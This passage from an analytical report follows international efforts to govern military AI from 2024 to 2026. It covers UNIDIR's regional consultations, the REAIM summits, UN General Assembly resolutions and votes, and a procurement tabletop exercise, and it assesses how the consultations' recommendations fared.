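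| Region | Independent third-party review | Access to all pre-deployment information |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.1% | 14.7% |
| Europe and North America | 16.1% | 3.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 4.4% | 13.2% |

The participants' votes do not represent official positions. Still, participants in Africa and the Asia-Pacific seem to have preferred to get the information themselves rather than rely on an outside reviewer.

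The most specific proposal is for transparency standards when larger states use AI against organised crime in small Caribbean states. Afina does not say what these standards would be. At a minimum, the larger state might have to tell its host which systems it is using, what data they collect and who is responsible for mistakes. Only a few governments are involved, so one could ask each of them whether it applies such standards. But the small states are in a weak position to insist on them, because they accept these operations for lack of their own resources.

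States wanted to know what each of the many forums on military AI was for, and wanted the forums to complement each other rather than compete. Afina lists several, including REAIM, the US Political Declaration, the CCW expert group, the First Committee, the Security Council and NATO. The report recommends coordination and clear communication. But different groups of states run these forums, and Afina does not propose anyone to coordinate them, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

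Afina also suggests learning from other fields and gives the example of the Montreux Document, a non-binding text that explains how existing international law applies to states' dealings with private military companies and lists good practices. A similar text on military AI might appeal to states that consider existing law sufficient and to states that want more guidance, but it would not satisfy those that want new prohibitions.

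The report recommends research on neglected topics, including data governance, dual-use technology, interoperability, computing power, the traceability of systems, and effects on human, environmental and economic security. Afina does not rank these topics or formulate research questions. This is the hardest recommendation to check, because almost any new study of military data would count as progress. UNIDIR would be an obvious candidate to do the research.

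**The meaning of "military domain".** Afina recommends that states consider which uses of AI future agreements should cover, since regions classify action against organised crime differently. States had not agreed on a boundary by the end of the 2025 consultations, and participants had found more doubtful cases. They asked whether "military domain" includes an army's use of ordinary cloud services and office software, or trade that helps to finance military capabilities. Another doubtful case is airport construction, which the armed forces carry out in some Latin American and Caribbean countries.

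Some participants suggested following the International Criminal Court, which looks at what people and organisations do rather than at their formal labels. The same cloud service might then count as military when it processes targeting data and as civilian when it handles payroll. In the 2026 report, Afina gives the term "the widest possible scope". This works for a summary of discussions, but a state asked to accept binding rules will want to know which of its systems they cover.

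## What followed at the REAIM summits and the UN, September 2024 to December 2026

### The Seoul summit and its Blueprint for Action

The Republic of Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, three months after the last of the consultations. The summit ended with a non-binding Blueprint for Action, which 61 states endorsed, compared with the 57 counted for the 2023 Call to Action. The United States endorsed the Blueprint. China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. The organisers have not invited Russia to the summits because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

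The Blueprint includes most of the points on which the regions had converged. It affirms that military AI must comply with international law, calls for safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences, and supports capacity-building. Afina reports that in 2025, participants from Africa welcomed its acknowledgement that armed groups might acquire and use AI. The Blueprint is vaguer on points that had divided the regions. It doesn't commit anyone to a treaty, and some states later complained that it did not specify which forms of human involvement are necessary or acceptable for particular uses.

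UNIDIR gives the consultations much of the credit for the Blueprint. In the 2026 report, Afina writes that Korea "crystallized" the regional perspectives in it. This is plausible, since Korea had convened all five meetings and could use what its officials heard there. But the overlap between the consultations and the Blueprint is weak evidence of influence, because several of the same themes, including human responsibility, were in the Call to Action before any consultation took place.

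The Blueprint calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, in wording very close to a 2022 pledge by the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Some Latin American and Caribbean states, whose region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, objected because they feared that such language could make the weapons seem legitimate.

The published report is unlikely to have had much effect on the Blueprint, because UNIDIR issued it in the month of the summit, when Korea had already discussed a draft of the Blueprint with some governments online. The organisers may have seen Afina's findings earlier, but they had also attended the meetings, so they already knew what states had said.

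The 2024 report had urged states to move from principles to practice, but the Blueprint mostly added more principles. A year later, many participants were still asking REAIM for guidance on how to apply both documents.

### The first UN resolution

The Netherlands and South Korea raised military AI at the UN two months after the Seoul summit. The Dutch government's *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) describes their resolution as the UN's first on the subject. The First Committee adopted it on 6 November 2024 with 165 votes in favour, including the United States and China. Russia and North Korea voted against it and six states abstained, according to Bos in *UN Backs Artificial Intelligence For Army*.

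The full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December as resolution 79/239. States affirm in the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. African and Latin American states had emphasised human rights law in the consultations, so its inclusion fits their approach. But the wording settles very little, because a government that thinks human rights law does not govern a particular military operation can accept it without changing its view.

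The resolution had well over twice as many supporters as the Blueprint. Supporting it also required less of states, since its main practical effect was to have the Secretary-General collect views and write a report. The result was mixed for the 2024 report's recommendation on coordinating forums. States that wanted to discuss military AI inside the UN now had a place to do so, but governments with few diplomats had one more process to follow.

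The Secretary-General released the report, with its summary of 31 states' views, in June 2025. UNIDIR also made a submission, which let it bring its findings into the UN process without going through REAIM. The submission is evidence of UNIDIR's access. Showing that the 2024 report led governments to change a position would require more evidence, such as a national statement citing it as a reason.

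### The 2025 consultations

Meanwhile, Spain, Korea and the Netherlands held a second round of regional meetings to prepare for the next summit.

| Date (2025) | Place | Region | Host or co-host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–21 May | Seoul | Asia-Pacific | Republic of Korea |
| 5 June | Geneva and online | Europe and North America | France |
| 17–18 June | Islamabad | West Asia and the Middle East | Pakistan |
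| 27–28 August | Nairobi | Africa | Kenya |
| 8–9 December | New York and online | Latin America and the Caribbean | Spain, Republic of Korea and the Netherlands |

The United States took part in the Geneva meeting. As in 2024, the Latin American and Caribbean meeting also covered the wider security domain. In four of the regions, UNIDIR followed the consultation with a one-day round table for companies, academics and civil society.

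Afina found that the range of views had not necessarily changed since 2024, but that more governments now had policies. Many African strategies for military AI, or efforts to write them, dated from 2024 and 2025. Participants took this as a sign that the first consultations had raised awareness. They may be right, but many governments had been waiting for the African Union's continental AI strategy before completing their own. The Union's Executive Council endorsed that strategy in July 2024, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the consultations.

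Participants also said that REAIM's discussions had informed their legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a weapon they develop or buy would be lawful to use. If the discussions have improved these reviews, they have helped carry out the 2024 recommendation to put principles into practice. Afina does not give an example of a review that turned out differently as a result.

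Participants also raised new technical worries. They asked what safeguards AI agents would need, given that agents carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. They discussed switches to stop a system that behaves unpredictably, and designs that let a failing system shut down safely, as a consumer device does when it overheats. Some also wanted to discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

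### The procurement exercise

UNIDIR says the tabletop exercise at each meeting came from a "direct recommendation" made in the 2024 consultations. This is the clearest documented effect of the first round, although UNIDIR was acting on a recommendation it had published itself.

In the exercise, participants played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems. These were an electronic warfare system to disrupt an enemy's radio and radar signals, a swarm of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance, and a system to support commanders' decisions, including decisions to use force. For each system, participants voted for the three assurances they would prioritize from UNIDIR's list of ten.

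The answers depended on the system. For decision support, regular legal reviews received between 16.1% and 18.5% of the votes in every region. For electronic warfare, the share ranged from 3% in West Asia and the Middle East to 23.3% in Europe and North America. Some participants said legal reviews matter especially for decision support because the system can affect how commanders apply humanitarian law and its advice can directly affect civilians. For the swarm, participants in four of the five regions gave the most votes to the supplier's responsibility for consistent reliability, while those in Latin America and the Caribbean preferred legal reviews.

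These percentages come from small groups. Afina publishes only shares, but the Latin American and Caribbean figures for electronic warfare are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, as they would be if eight people had cast three votes each. The figures for Europe and North America are consistent with ten people, and those for Africa with about 45. One vote in the smallest group accounted for about four percentage points, so differences of a few points between regions mean very little. The similar support for legal reviews of decision-support systems is still interesting because it appeared in all five groups.

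Many participants in the discussions wanted suppliers to hand over all maintenance to the buyer after a sale, but most of them also said that their countries lacked the people and technical capacity to maintain advanced systems. Independent reviewers could supply some of the missing expertise, though participants worried about showing them confidential information. One suggestion was to have another government department or a parliamentary body do the reviews.

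In the second part, participants reviewed an incident in which an AI system had caused unintended harm. They proposed suspending the system, preserving evidence and reconstructing how people had made the decision. They also wanted contracts to specify who would be liable, since a buyer in a poorer country might otherwise have no effective legal claim against a foreign supplier. The exercise turned the 2024 report's general call for auditable systems into terms that a government could put in a contract.

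### Why states did not endorse the REAIM texts

The 2025 meetings also produced the best available account of why governments attend REAIM but do not endorse its documents. Some states lacked a national policy or preferred the UN, but states also raised substantive objections. Some thought the texts paid too little attention to the gap between countries that can develop AI and those that cannot. Others saw REAIM as Western-led and suspected double standards. Some feared that states would apply a voluntary text unevenly, particularly because it expected no more of countries with advanced AI than of others.

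Many European and North American representatives liked how the Blueprint treated risk. Latin American and Caribbean states wanted more emphasis on preventing risks, and some gave this as a reason for not endorsing the Blueprint. A stronger text might have won some of them over, but it might also have lost governments that endorsed it because it was mild.

Other obstacles were administrative. A few states said they first saw the Blueprint at the summit, too late to get the approval they needed from several ministries. Delegates had trouble with visas, and the organisers relied on English. Officials who knew the subject moved to other posts without passing on what they had learned. The organisers could fix some of these problems by circulating drafts earlier and providing translations.

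Afina concludes that states that did not endorse were not necessarily unwilling to engage, since many of them kept attending the consultations. The number of endorsements therefore understates interest in REAIM.

### A second resolution, without the United States

Korea and the Netherlands submitted their next resolution in autumn 2025, before the last regional consultation. According to a United Nations transcript of its introduction in the First Committee, the resolution had 63 co-sponsors, and its main addition was a set of informal exchanges among states.

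This time the United States voted against the resolution, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United States said the resolution risked leading to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly then adopted it in December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. China voted in favour.

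The resolution provided for a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states were to discuss the Secretary-General's conclusions, proposals for norms, and next steps, and the office would write a factual summary for the First Committee. This partly met the 2024 recommendation for formal meetings where states exchange information, but Afina had wanted regular meetings and the resolution provided for only one.

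Another resolution put to a vote that day demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, which shows how support can shrink when a resolution makes a specific demand. Russia voted against it, and so did France, the United Kingdom and the United States, even though those three had made their own pledge on human control in 2022. Governments may share a principle and still object to the text or forum that others propose for it.

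### A Coruña

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Reuters reported at the time that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, down from 61 in Seoul. The United States and China declined to endorse it. The declaration's 20 principles covered topics such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training.

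Several of these bear on the 2024 recommendations about training and evaluation, but fewer governments endorsed them. Administrative problems may explain part of the drop in endorsements, because the Latin American and Caribbean consultation had ended less than two months before the summit, which left little time to change a draft and get it approved. These problems don't explain the American decision well, since the United States had endorsed both earlier documents. The decision is more consistent with its vote against resolution 80/58 a few months before. Even so, Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

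### The Geneva exchanges

The informal exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend.

Experts nevertheless described the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants feared that such systems speed up combat decisions until people have too little time for informed judgement, raising the risk of escalation and civilian deaths. Many participants also insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

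States considered options including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and simply exchanging information. They did not agree on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, so the treaty dispute of 2024 remained unresolved. Participants largely agreed, however, that more consultations would be useful.

States agreed more about where to talk. According to Just Security, most wanted a new UN process open to every member state, and many favoured an open-ended working group as the format. Several wanted the group to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. That would serve the 2024 recommendations on coordination and practical work if states did not simply add the group to the existing forums.

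Russia said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers. It called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions. It proposed holding the new talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all UN members and works by consensus. But the United States had opposed the commission's agenda item on emerging technologies, so the commission could meet only informally in 2026. Just Security suggests that Russia's proposal was perhaps mischievous.

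China supported a new UN process and used the occasion to criticise American oversight of AI companies. Just Security expects it to be cautious in practice about anything that would limit its military advantages. The positions of the three powers since Seoul depend partly on the forum:

| Step | Overall support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | 61 endorsements | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
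| First Committee vote on the first resolution, November 2024 | 165 to 2, 6 abstentions | For | For | Against |
| Assembly vote on resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167 to 5 | Against | For | Against |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 endorsements | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| Geneva exchanges, June 2026 | No vote | Absent | Attended | Attended |

China has supported talks at the UN but declined to endorse the last two REAIM documents. The United States initially supported both tracks but later supported neither text. Russia opposed both resolutions but came to Geneva. Just Security argues that a consensus rule might make a UN process more acceptable to Washington and Moscow because either could block an outcome it disliked. Either could also use the rule to prevent the process from producing any outcome.

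On the last day of the exchanges, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, meant as a permanent home for research, dialogue and capacity-building. The centre is the most direct institutional response so far to the 2024 report's recommendations on training and research, and it again came from UNIDIR.

### The third resolution and the Nairobi summit

Many states wanted to see what the CCW review conference in November 2026 would decide about the autonomous weapons talks before committing to a new process. But the First Committee, which would make the next UN decision, met before the conference. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed to more talks, aiming to develop regulations by 2028, but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

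Korea and the Netherlands submitted a resolution on military AI for a third year. The UN had adopted it by early November, according to the Korean government's article *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* on Korea.net. Given the date, this would have been the First Committee's vote. The article's summary gives no vote count. Its keywords include "structured dialogue", so the resolution probably provides for further talks of that kind.

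The term suggests something more organised than the June exchanges but less ambitious than an open-ended working group. It leaves open whether states could negotiate a text in the dialogue and whether one government could block the result. If the dialogue meets regularly, it will be closer to the formal exchanges Afina recommended in 2024 than the single meeting of 2026 was.

The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's drafts in early December. By 4 December 2026 it had passed another First Committee text, a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). It has therefore probably voted on the Korean-Dutch resolution too, and a defeat would be very surprising after the majorities of the previous two years.

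REAIM is also continuing, although some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last summit. Kenya announced at the Geneva exchanges that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. It will be the first in Africa, and Nairobi is also where African states met for both rounds of consultations. Just Security suggests that the organisers could give countries in the global south better access to the companies that develop the technology. This would suit African governments that hope to build local systems. In 2025, participants also asked REAIM for a written long-term strategy, a permanent contact point, and a way to pass knowledge on to new officials.
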